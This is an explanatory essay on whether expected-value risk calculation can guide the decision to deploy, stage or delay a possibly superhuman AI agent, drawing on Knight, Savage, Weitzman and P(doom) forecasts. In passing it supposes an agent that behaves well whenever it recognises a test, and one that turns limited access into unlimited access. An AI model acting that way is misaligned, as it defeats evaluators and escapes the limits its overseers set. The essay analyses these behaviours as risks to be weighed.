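# Can risk be calculated for a superhuman agent whose behaviour cannot be predicted?

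## What a risk calculation needs, and which parts may be missing

A risk calculation is a way of choosing between courses of action whose outcomes are uncertain. For each course, the person doing it lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the products. The total is the expected value of that course, and the usual advice is to take the course with the highest total. Risk calculus is the general name for this method, and insurers, engineers and investors all rely on versions of it.

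People disagree about whether risk calculation suits advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI systems will come to outperform people at nearly everything, and that such a system, pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could do irreparable damage. Companies and governments deciding whether to release such systems would like to know how large the danger is. But a risk calculation needs probabilities, and people would have to estimate how likely a system more capable than themselves is to behave in particular ways, with no earlier cases to consult. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts were arguing about how to choose without reliable probabilities long before anyone raised the problem for AI, and most of the tools in the debate come from them.

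### The parts of a decision problem

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, breaks a choice into several parts. Thoma's *Decision Theory* illustrates them with a person deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The acts are the person's options, which are to live on the boat or stay in the home town. The states of the world are conditions outside the person's control that affect the result, here whether the boat is seaworthy. Each combination of an act and a state yields an outcome, such as a year aboard with storm damage. Each outcome has a value, usually called its utility, and each state has a probability. A rule uses these numbers to select an act.

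Thoma's would-be sailor values a year on a sound boat at 200, a year on an unsound one at 20, and staying at home at 100 in either case. If the chances that the boat is sound are even, the boat has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Home has 100, so the rule of highest expected value favours the boat. In general, for an act A and states S₁ to Sₘ,

EV(A) = p(S₁) × v(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₘ) × v(A, Sₘ),

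where p(S) is the probability of a state and v(A, S) is the value of the outcome that A produces in that state.

The states must exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The values must show how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when rain is 60% likely. The walker rates getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella in hand at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it 4. If the ratings are instead 2, 4 and 8, their order is the same but leaving the umbrella becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each,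 does not change which choice is better, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between values matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three readings of probability that fit the formula equally well. A probability may be a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim; an objective chance, meaning a feature of the world that doesn't depend on what anyone believes; or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The difference, which hardly matters for a coin, matters a great deal for a superhuman agent. Hardly anyone denies that a person can have a credence about what such an agent will do, but people disagree about whether the evidence warrants any particular one.

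The decision rule is also a separate part. Someone who has acts, states, outcomes and values but no probabilities cannot compute an expected value. They still have a decision problem, and can apply a rule that does not need probabilities, such as comparing acts only by their worst outcomes.

### What sets a superhuman agent apart

A superhuman agent is a system that pursues goals and outperforms the best humans at most of the tasks that matter for reaching them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Machines have since surpassed the best humans in fields well beyond board games. But a chess program is superhuman only at chess. The worrying case is a system with goals in the wider world, where the tasks that matter include writing software, raising money, persuading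 people and recovering from setbacks.

Most large hazards do not make choices. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from its position and speed, and publishing the result does not change the path. A reactor is harder to assess because it has thousands of components and a human crew, but its valves fail for physical reasons, and engineers can test other valves of the same make. Burglars and enemy armies do make choices, and they study the defences. Even so, a guard can usefully ask what he would do in the burglar's place, because the two are about equally clever. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921), an economist's study of why businesses earn profits, distinguishes the ability to forecast other people's conduct from scientific judgement about natural phenomena.

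The guard's method works much less well against a superhuman agent. The agent may know things that the assessor does not, and so have options that the assessor has never considered. It may also respond to the assessment itself, for instance by behaving well whenever it recognises a test. An asteroid is easier to assess, even if it might do much more damage, because it has no hidden knowledge and does not react to being assessed.

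### The deployment table

Suppose a developer has finished building a system that may well be a superhuman agent. It has three acts open to it. It can deploy the system widely at once. It can stage the release, which means limited use with stopping points at which the developer decides again whether to go on. Or it can delay and leave the system switched off. There are two states: the agent proves benign, or it proves disastrous. The outcomes have these values:

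| Act | Agent proves benign | Agent proves disastrous |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deploy | 100 | −1000 |
| Stage | 60 | −80 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 |

The units are invented and have no meaning outside this example, but the values reflect some judgements. They assume that deploying a disastrous agent is ten times as bad as deploying a benign one is good. Staging reduces the benefit of a benign agent from 100 to 60 and the loss from a disastrous one from 1000 to 80. Delay is set at zero, and the other values are measured relative to it.

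Let p be the probability that the agent proves disastrous, so that the probability of its proving benign is 1 − p. The expected values are then:

- Deploy: 100(1 − p) − 1000p = 100 − 1100p
- Stage: 60(1 − p) − 80p = 60 − 140p
- Delay: 0

Each additional percentage point of p lowers the expected value of deploying by 11 units and that of staging by 1.4 units. The two are equal when 40 = 960p, so p is one in 24, or about 4.2%. Staging and delay are equal when 60 = 140p, so p is about 42.9%. Deploying is therefore best below 4.2%, staging is best between 4.2% and 42.9%, and delay is best above 42.9%. Between 4.2% and about 9.1%, deploying still has a positive expected value, but staging has a higher one.

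| p | Deploy | Stage | Delay | Highest expected value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | 89 | 58.6 | 0 | Deploy |
| 5% | 45 | 53 | 0 | Stage |
| 10% | −10 | 46 | 0 | Stage |
| 50% | −450 | −10 | 0 | Delay |

How precisely the developer needs to know p depends on how close p is to a point where the best choice changes. Two advisers who estimate p at 5% and 40% differ by a factor of eight, but both would stage the release. Estimates of 2% and 6% would lead to different recommendations, even though they are much closer together. The points where the best choice changes also depend on the invented values. If the loss from deploying a disastrous agent were 10,000 instead of 1,000, deploying would be best only if p were below about 0.4%.

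Two columns are a drastic simplification, because a real agent might be benign in nearly every use and ruinous in one. As Thoma explains, the statistician Leonard Savage used the term "grand world" for a decision problem that specifies every eventuality relevant to the choice. People actually solve coarser "small world" versions. The philosopher James Joyce holds that using a small-world version is rational to the extent that one has good reason to think the grand-world version would give the same answer. The sailor can check this for the boat by adding more columns, such as one for running out of money. If an agent has options that its assessors have not thought of, nobody can write out the grand-world version, and Joyce's condition becomes very hard to meet. The table can still show how methods of choice differ when applied to the same facts, but a real developer cannot use it to decide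 what to do.

The arithmetic also assumes that p is the same in every row. The agent's character is set before the developer decides, and the decision affects only how much good or harm follows. Newcomb's problem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows what can happen when an assumption of this kind fails. A predictor offers a player a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that the player would take both. If the prediction is 90% likely to be right whichever choice the player makes, weighting the outcomes by their probability given the choice makes the closed box alone worth $900,000 and both boxes together $101,000. A player who reasons instead that the money is already in the box or it isn't will conclude that taking both is worth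 $1,000 more, whatever the probability. Experts still disagree about which calculation is right. The deployment table avoids this dispute by treating the agent's character as already fixed, so that p is the same whatever the developer decides.

### Which parts can go missing

So far, somebody has been able to supply the probability p. Knight argued that for a large class of decisions nobody can, at least not in the way an insurer can. He based this on a comparison of the ways people arrive at probabilities. Arithmetic gives a one in six chance for each face of a perfect die, so nobody needs to throw it hundreds of thousands of times to find out. Arithmetic can't give the chance that a building will burn down, so an insurer counts past fires among similar buildings. Knight observed that once the frequency is known, pooling many cases turns the hazard into an ordinary cost. Champagne makers,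 for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and add the loss to the price.

A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has neither resource. The case is too unusual for anyone to tabulate enough similar ones. The manufacturer still forms an estimate, and probably a second estimate of how far to trust the first. Knight thought it misleading to call these estimates objective probabilities. He kept the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. "Knightian uncertainty" now means a situation in which one can list the outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them. Thoma records a different convention, in which "uncertainty" covers cases where a person can judge the probabilities subjectively and "ignorance" covers cases where the person cannot.

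The first superhuman agent would resemble the factory much more than the die or the building. One could still look for a reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a frequency, such as earlier AI systems or dangerous new technologies in general. Knight conceded that some class is always available "if the bars are let down", but he found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the proportion of factory extensions that had succeeded. He took more seriously the idea of grouping cases by the person judging them instead of by the situation, and asking how often that person has been right before. This is roughly the argument for listening to forecasters with good records, but it applies to an unprecedented event only if skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to it. Knight also regarded the difference between counted frequencies and mere estimates as one of degree, since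 no group of insured buildings is perfectly uniform and probably no case is without any basis for comparison.

Knight wrote that when only a single case is at stake, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, a concession that people who cite him against calculation tend to leave out. For example, someone who must bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that it contains red and black ones, has to act as if the chances were even. He added that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as entirely isolated, except when a decision puts their whole fortune or life at stake. Releasing an agent that might be disastrous for everyone looks like that exception on a larger scale, because there would be no later cases to average out the loss and there is no second civilisation to pool it with. Knight's distinction therefore cannot settle whether the developer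 should give up on estimating p, but it does establish that p would be a judgement that nobody can check against a frequency.

Probabilities are not the only part of a risk calculation that can be missing. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of policies whose effects run for decades, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define deep uncertainty more broadly. A decision is deeply uncertain when the parties to it do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that relates the main driving forces to one another, the probabilities of the quantities in that model, or the values of the outcomes. Knight's problem concerns the probabilities, and a group can have the other two problems even if every member is willing to supply a number for p.

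Disagreement about the model undermines a risk calculation before anyone assigns probabilities. Lempert and colleagues describe the dispute over World3, the computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. It linked population, industrial capital, food, resources and pollution in 149 equations and tables, and it tended strongly to produce growth followed by collapse. Economists objected that it had no prices, which in a real economy lead people to use scarce materials more sparingly or find substitutes. Critics also argued that a modeller using the same structure in about 1900 would have predicted catastrophe for the coming century, because nobody could then foresee the Green Revolution in farming. Better probabilities for the model's inputs would not have answered either objection, because both were about what the model left out, and the data that could have settled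 the dispute would not be available for decades.

The same thing can happen in the deployment table with p held fixed. Staging has a loss of only 80 because of a factual belief that limited use limits the damage. An adviser who thinks a disastrous agent would turn limited access into unlimited access would write −1000 in that cell. Staging would then be worse than deploying if the agent is benign and no better if it is disastrous, leaving a choice between deploying and delaying, with delay the better option once p exceeds 9.1%. Advisers can also disagree about values. Someone who expects the agent to cure diseases will count delay as a loss instead of zero, and someone who cares a great deal about future generations may think a disaster is far worse than −1000.

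Lempert and colleagues are blunter than Knight about probabilities. They see no way of knowing the likelihood of events that could dominate the long-term future, such as a radical technical innovation or a political revolution. They think asking experts more carefully does not help much, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. They also expect each party to a dispute to pick the probabilities that favour what it already wants. A firm eager to release its system could easily arrive at a p of 3%, and its critics at 50%.

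These objections are serious but limited in scope. Lempert and colleagues grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold, and that a single decision maker might become confident in one set of probabilities. Much of their complaint is about what many parties with different interests can use together. Their cases also concern sustainable development and climate over a century or so. Their argument extends to a superhuman agent that might arrive much sooner only if the agent's novelty prevents reliable forecasting as distance in time does, which is plausible but needs a separate argument.

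The list of outcomes can be incomplete as well, a condition called unawareness. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. An outcome nobody has thought of has no column in the table, so the calculation omits it whatever the choice of p.

The developer's calculation depends on whether it has a value of p that it could defend to someone who did not already share its view. The value need not be exact, but the reasons for it must be good enough to place it below 4.2%, between 4.2% and 42.9%, or above 42.9%. Even with a defensible p, calculating expected utility might be a poor way to decide. Thoma points out that expected utility theory could be the right standard for judging a choice and still a bad guide for making one, if people are so poor at working out the numbers that they would choose better with simpler rules. If there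 is no defensible p, the developer still has to deploy, stage or delay, and needs another rule for choosing between them.

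## The case for putting a probability on everything

Bayesians hold that the developer always has a value for p, because a rational person has a credence in every claim that bears on a decision, including claims about things that have never happened. On this view, ignorance about a superhuman agent is a credence that new evidence would easily shift, and Knight's manufacturer with the unrepeatable factory extension differs from an insurer only in having less data. The main arguments for this view don't depend on the subject matter, so if they succeed for horse races, they also succeed for superhuman agents.

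### Bets that lose for certain

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proposed measuring a person's credence, or degree of belief, by the bets they would accept. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and would buy or sell at that price. Credences must then obey the laws of probability, or a bookmaker could offer a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses the person money whatever happens.

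The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its denial. Suppose an adviser has these credences about whether the developer's agent is disastrous. The adviser will pay a bookmaker 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the agent proves disastrous, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it proves benign. Each bet looks fair to the adviser on its own, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so the adviser spends $1.02 to receive $1. If both credences were 0.45, the adviser would instead sell both tickets to the bookmaker for a total of 90 cents and owe $1. The adviser can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the two credences add up to 1.

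An adviser can decline to bet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that the argument needs a person who will always take one side or the other of any bet, and he wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to. An adviser who would buy the disaster ticket at 5 cents or less, sell it at 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between is safe from the bookmaker without settling on a single value of p.

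Defenders often reply that the argument isn't about losing money. Vineberg (2016), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, notes that Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and philosophers still argue about what he meant it to show. On one common reading, it shows that the adviser values the same two tickets inconsistently, at $1.02 when buying them one at a time and at $1 when buying them as a pair. But *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the whole practice of judging credences by the choices they lead to.

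Another argument involves no bets. *Should we agree?* (2022), a blog post on the norms of belief, distinguishes betting arguments from epistemic ones, which usually appeal to accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so a lower score is more accurate. Credences of 0.51 in both claims score 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whichever claim is true, while credences of 0.5 in both score 0.5000. The adviser could therefore become more accurate without learning anything about the agent, just by lowering both credences to 0.5 so that they add up to 1.

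Both arguments constrain how credences fit together but don't determine how high each one should be. An adviser who puts disaster at 1% and a benign outcome at 99% satisfies both, and so does one who puts disaster at 99% and a benign outcome at 1%.

### What a choice reveals

Leonard Savage started from preferences between acts instead of betting prices. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he set out six basic axioms of rational preference and, according to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics archive, derived both a numerical probability and a utility function from them. His best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two acts should depend only on how their consequences differ. If two release plans would do exactly the same harm with a disastrous agent, the developer should choose between them by comparing what they would do with a benign one. Savage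 proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. An earlier theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had covered only gambles with known odds, such as those in a casino.

The probabilities can be found by comparing bets on uncertain events with bets on a wheel. Suppose a developer can choose between a prize if the agent proves disastrous and the same prize if the wheel stops on red. The red part is enlarged until the developer has no preference between the two bets. If that happens when red covers a tenth of the wheel, the developer's probability of disaster, p, is 10%. The method assumes that the prize would be worth as much to the developer after the disaster as without it, which is false for a large enough disaster.

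Everyday choices provide the same kind of information less precisely. A developer who says nobody can put a number on p, but then stages the release, is acting like someone whose p is between 4.2% and 42.9%. One who delays is acting like someone whose p is above 42.9%. Bayesians conclude that someone who refuses to state a probability still has one, and that refusing only makes it harder for others to check.

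This conclusion is premature, because the choice matches those ranges only if the developer accepts the values in the deployment table. A developer who delays may think that p is only 10% but that a disastrous agent would cause a loss of more than 540 even under a staged release. Or the developer may have compared the acts by their worst outcomes, without using probabilities. Savage's theorem shows that an observer can describe a consistent person as having probabilities, whether or not the person used any.

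In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar result with a different argument. He called a plan admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. His complete class theorem shows that, in a problem with finitely many states and under some technical conditions, every admissible plan has the highest expected value for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Anyone who chooses an admissible plan therefore chooses as if they had assigned probabilities to the states.

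Suppose the developer considers a fourth act, a small pilot worth 20 if the agent is benign and −40 if it is disastrous. Neither staging nor delay beats the pilot in both states, but tossing a coin between them gives an average of 30 with a benign agent and −40 with a disastrous one, which is better than the pilot in the first state and equal in the second. No value of p makes the pilot the best choice, so Wald's theorem gives a good reason to drop it. But the other three acts are all admissible, since each is best for some range of p, and the theorem does not help the developer choose among them.

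### Where the first probability comes from

Bayesians use Bayes' rule to update a credence when they see new evidence. They call the credence before the update the prior and the credence after it the posterior. The rule keeps credences consistent, but consistent credences can still be badly wrong. Binmore gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly. As long as her bets are consistent with each other, her probabilities satisfy Savage's axioms just as well as those of someone who knows the wheel's true odds.

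Evidence can correct a bad prior. Bayesians cite theorems showing that posteriors converge on the true probabilities as observations accumulate, provided that the number of states is finite and the prior gives each a nonzero probability. But the speed of convergence depends on the prior, and the developer of the first superhuman agent must decide before making many observations. Bayesian statisticians often avoid this difficulty by using a prior that has worked well in similar problems, which Binmore accepts. But this requires a record of similar problems, so it raises Knight's reference class problem again.

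When there is no record of past outcomes, the traditional way to assign probabilities is the principle of indifference, associated with the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. This works well for a die, whose faces are all alike. But there is no natural way to list what a superhuman agent might do, so the probabilities depend on how the developer writes the list.

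| How the developer divides the possibilities | p | Deploy | Stage | Delay | Best act |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Benign; disastrous | 1/2 | −450 | −10 | 0 | Delay |
| Does as intended; has odd but harmless goals; disastrous | 1/3 | −266.7 | 13.3 | 0 | Stage |
| A hundred possible sets of goals, one of them disastrous | 1/100 | 89 | 58.6 | 0 | Deploy |

The developer knows the same amount about the agent in every row. Splitting "benign" into two kinds changes the best act from delay to staging, and splitting it into 99 kinds makes immediate deployment best. A pessimist could just as easily list a hundred sets of goals, 99 of them disastrous, and get a p of 99%.

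Binmore thinks any method of computing a prior from the list of possibilities alone has the same defect, including the more sophisticated method of maximising entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution compatible with what one knows. He asks how someone who knows nothing about the likelihood of the possibilities could be sure of having the right list.

Many Bayesians agree and give up the principle except where there is a real symmetry, as with the die. They think the developer should form a prior by judging what it knows, such as how it trained the system and how earlier systems behaved. This is more sensible than counting labels, but one adviser could still arrive at 3% and another at 50% without either breaking a rule. The coherence arguments cannot show which of them has read the evidence better, so published estimates of AI catastrophe need some other support.

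### Savage's limit on his own theory

As Binmore reads him, Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside what he called a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea through two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, but in a large world there are some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them.

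Binmore connects this limit to the way Savage expected people to arrive at a prior. A person starts with gut feelings. She imagines each course that future evidence might take and asks what she would believe at the end of it. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them, trusting some more than others, until they are consistent. They imply a single prior only at that point, and she then uses Bayes' rule merely to avoid having to remember them all. Savage revised his own choices between some gambles in this way after the economist Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

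The procedure requires the person to foresee everything she might learn. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. This is a severe problem for the developer of a superhuman agent, because assessors cannot say in advance how they would respond to tactics they have not thought of. A chess program is much easier to handle. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, and a Bayesian can sensibly bet on a program that no human can beat.

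Benk and Sokol (2026) make a related criticism in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that many studies of whether people rely on AI advice to the right degree take a large-world problem and fix its goals, options and states in advance, which removes most of what makes the real decision hard. The two-column deployment table does the same.

Bayesians can reply that every method relies on a simplified picture. A rule that compares worst outcomes also needs a list of outcomes, and it can fail just as badly if the worst one is missing. The developer has to act on the list it has now, but it can reserve some probability for "something else" and revise the list after a surprise. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) discusses models of learning that can take in new concepts in this way.

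The reply shows that the developer has no small-world alternative, but it doesn't show that rationality requires a single probability. Savage's argument for updating by Bayes' rule assumes that the person has already thought through the event she learns about. After a surprise, she may have good reason to rethink her other probabilities, and the axioms don't specify how. Binmore regards Bayesian decision theory as at least as good a modelling tool as any other, and objects only to calling it the one rational way to decide in all situations.

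### Allowing for mistakes in the calculation

Someone who has calculated a probability may have made a mistake, and a Bayesian can put a probability on that too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The laws of probability then give

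P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument yields one in a billion, has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if flawed, leaves a one in 100 risk. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. The total is also about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

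A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical journals suggesting that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They distinguish mistakes in the calculation, in the model of the particular case and in the underlying theory. Even in hospitals, where a miscalculation can kill, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within.

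Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the yearly risk from such matter below two in a billion. The analysis had about 30 steps, and an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. It did contain a mistake. It relied partly on the Earth's having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument. Their new estimate was lower still, under one in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

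Extremely small risk estimates look odd once we include the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if his argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were only one in a billion, the total risk would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is vastly larger.

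The formula can also lower an estimate. If the report gives a very high probability, doubt about its argument will reduce it, while a moderate probability may hardly change. Safety arguments remain useful, because adding a second one that rests on different assumptions reduces the chance that both fail. Ord and colleagues praise the Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis for doing this with black holes. The first argument is that any black hole would evaporate. The second is that even if one were stable, it would keep an electric charge. The third is that even a stable and neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

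The correction can change the developer's decision. Suppose its engineers have an argument that p is 0.1%, well within the range where deploying is best. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster would be 50% if it were, then p is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 5.1%. Staging is now better, with an expected value of about 53 against 44 for deploying.

This is a strength of the Bayesian approach, since it includes the developer's doubts about its own reasoning in the calculation. But someone still has to supply the probability of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest term to estimate and that, for the collider, few would dispute that people have very little idea of it. The result therefore still depends on a prior, though less than it would without the safety argument, and when that argument is weak the reduction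 is small.

### When the losses have no limit

Even a person with a complete set of probabilities may be unable to calculate an expected value, because the total is finite only if the probabilities of worse disasters shrink faster than the losses grow. The disaster column of the deployment table could be extended to worse and worse disasters, with a 1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000, and so on. Each of these contributes −10 to the expected value, so the total falls without limit. If each disaster were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the contributions would be −10, −1, −0.1 and so on, and the total would never fall below about −11.1.

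Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes they do not. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to secure one extra unit for people in the distant future. The poorer the future turns out to be, the more that unit is worth. If y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, he values the unit in proportion to e^(−ηy), where η is a positive number measuring aversion to risk. Its expected value is therefore proportional to

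∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where f(y) is the probability density of y. If y follows a normal distribution whose spread is known, the integral is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and Weitzman assumes that they start from a prior which never quite rules out very large spreads. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into Student's t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the t distribution has fat tails, meaning that it gives extreme outcomes much more probability. Its tails shrink only as a power of y while the value of the extra unit grows exponentially, so the integral is infinite. Weitzman called the general result the dismal theorem. More data does not help as long as the amount is finite, because extreme disasters are rare and hardly ever appear in it.

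Weitzman himself removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, but he objected that the answer then depends on the floor. If η is 2 and a catastrophe is treated like an individual death, a standard valuation of a human life puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. He presumed that civilisation calls for a much higher valuation. His example of one ten times higher puts the floor at about 0.1%, but he was highly unsure of the right figure. In a later article, he wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

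William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that Weitzman's result needs two strong assumptions: the distribution of consumption has a sufficiently fat tail, and the marginal value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He finds the second unrealistic because societies tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive. Under that assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million.

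Nordhaus also tested the first assumption against economic history. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that severe falls in output were common but that their distribution had too thin a tail, unless people are about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman supposed. *Testing the dismal theorem* found more mixed evidence in estimates of climate damage from three widely used models. Two did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates. Nordhaus's data are weak evidence about a superhuman agent, because no country in them suffered anything like the disaster people fear. He himself listed "robotic enslavement" among extreme events that deserve attention.

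His asteroid example is a good reason to adopt a bounded utility function, in which no outcome is worse than some finite limit. Expected values then always exist. But near the limit, a much worse disaster counts as only slightly worse, and the developer must still decide where to set the limit. If the developer changes the −1000 in the deployment table to −1,000,000 and leaves everything else alone, deploying is best only when p is below about 0.004%, or one in 25,000, instead of 4.2%. Staging remains best from there up to 42.9%. Advisers who put p at 2% and 6% disagreed before, but both would now stage the release.

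With the larger loss, the exact value of p therefore matters less over a wide range, provided that staging limits the damage. If the loss under staging also grew a thousandfold, to −80,000, delay would be best at any p above about 0.075%. A developer who still wanted to deploy with a possible loss of a million would need an extremely reliable safety argument. If a flaw in the argument would leave only a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of a flaw would still have to be below 0.4%.

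## The case that estimates of AI catastrophe are too weak to guide decisions

People who publish a probability of AI catastrophe, often called their P(doom), rarely claim to have calculated it. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A developer who took p to be 10% would release the system in stages, but sceptics think this decision would be based on little more than a guess.

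### Ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In their view, a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens some citizens and must give them a reason they could accept, and a forecaster's word isn't enough. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they allow that companies may find them helpful. The developer in the deployment table is a company, but a disastrous agent would mostly harm people outside it, who could also ask for a reason.

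A forecaster might reason from past cases, as an insurer does. The choice of those cases, known as the reference class, hardly matters for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that risk estimates might differ by 20% depending on the data used. It matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that when Greece seemed about to leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still have treated the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these helps much with the main unknowns, which are whether people will build a superintelligent system and whether they will lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Knight, regard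 the difference between AI catastrophe and ordinary cases as one of degree.

A forecaster might instead deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relationship between energy and frequency to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers try to predict how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than any in the asteroid calculation. Even if it were right, it could not be used to estimate whether people could control the resulting AI.

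The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Forecasters who cannot explain a number may still ask people to trust it because their past forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that judgements about AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude and that nobody can find out who is good at making them.

Narayanan and Kapoor still defend the argument. In 2026 they reposted the essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises an AI forecasting panel that he considers extremely valuable. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement*, they accept expected-value reasoning for pandemics, where it shows that governments spend far too little on preparation. They reject extending it to existential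 risk from AI.

### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements. From June to October 2022, the institute brought together 169 people to forecast long-term threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another.

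The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. Few participants changed their minds, even though they had argued for months and could earn money by persuading others.

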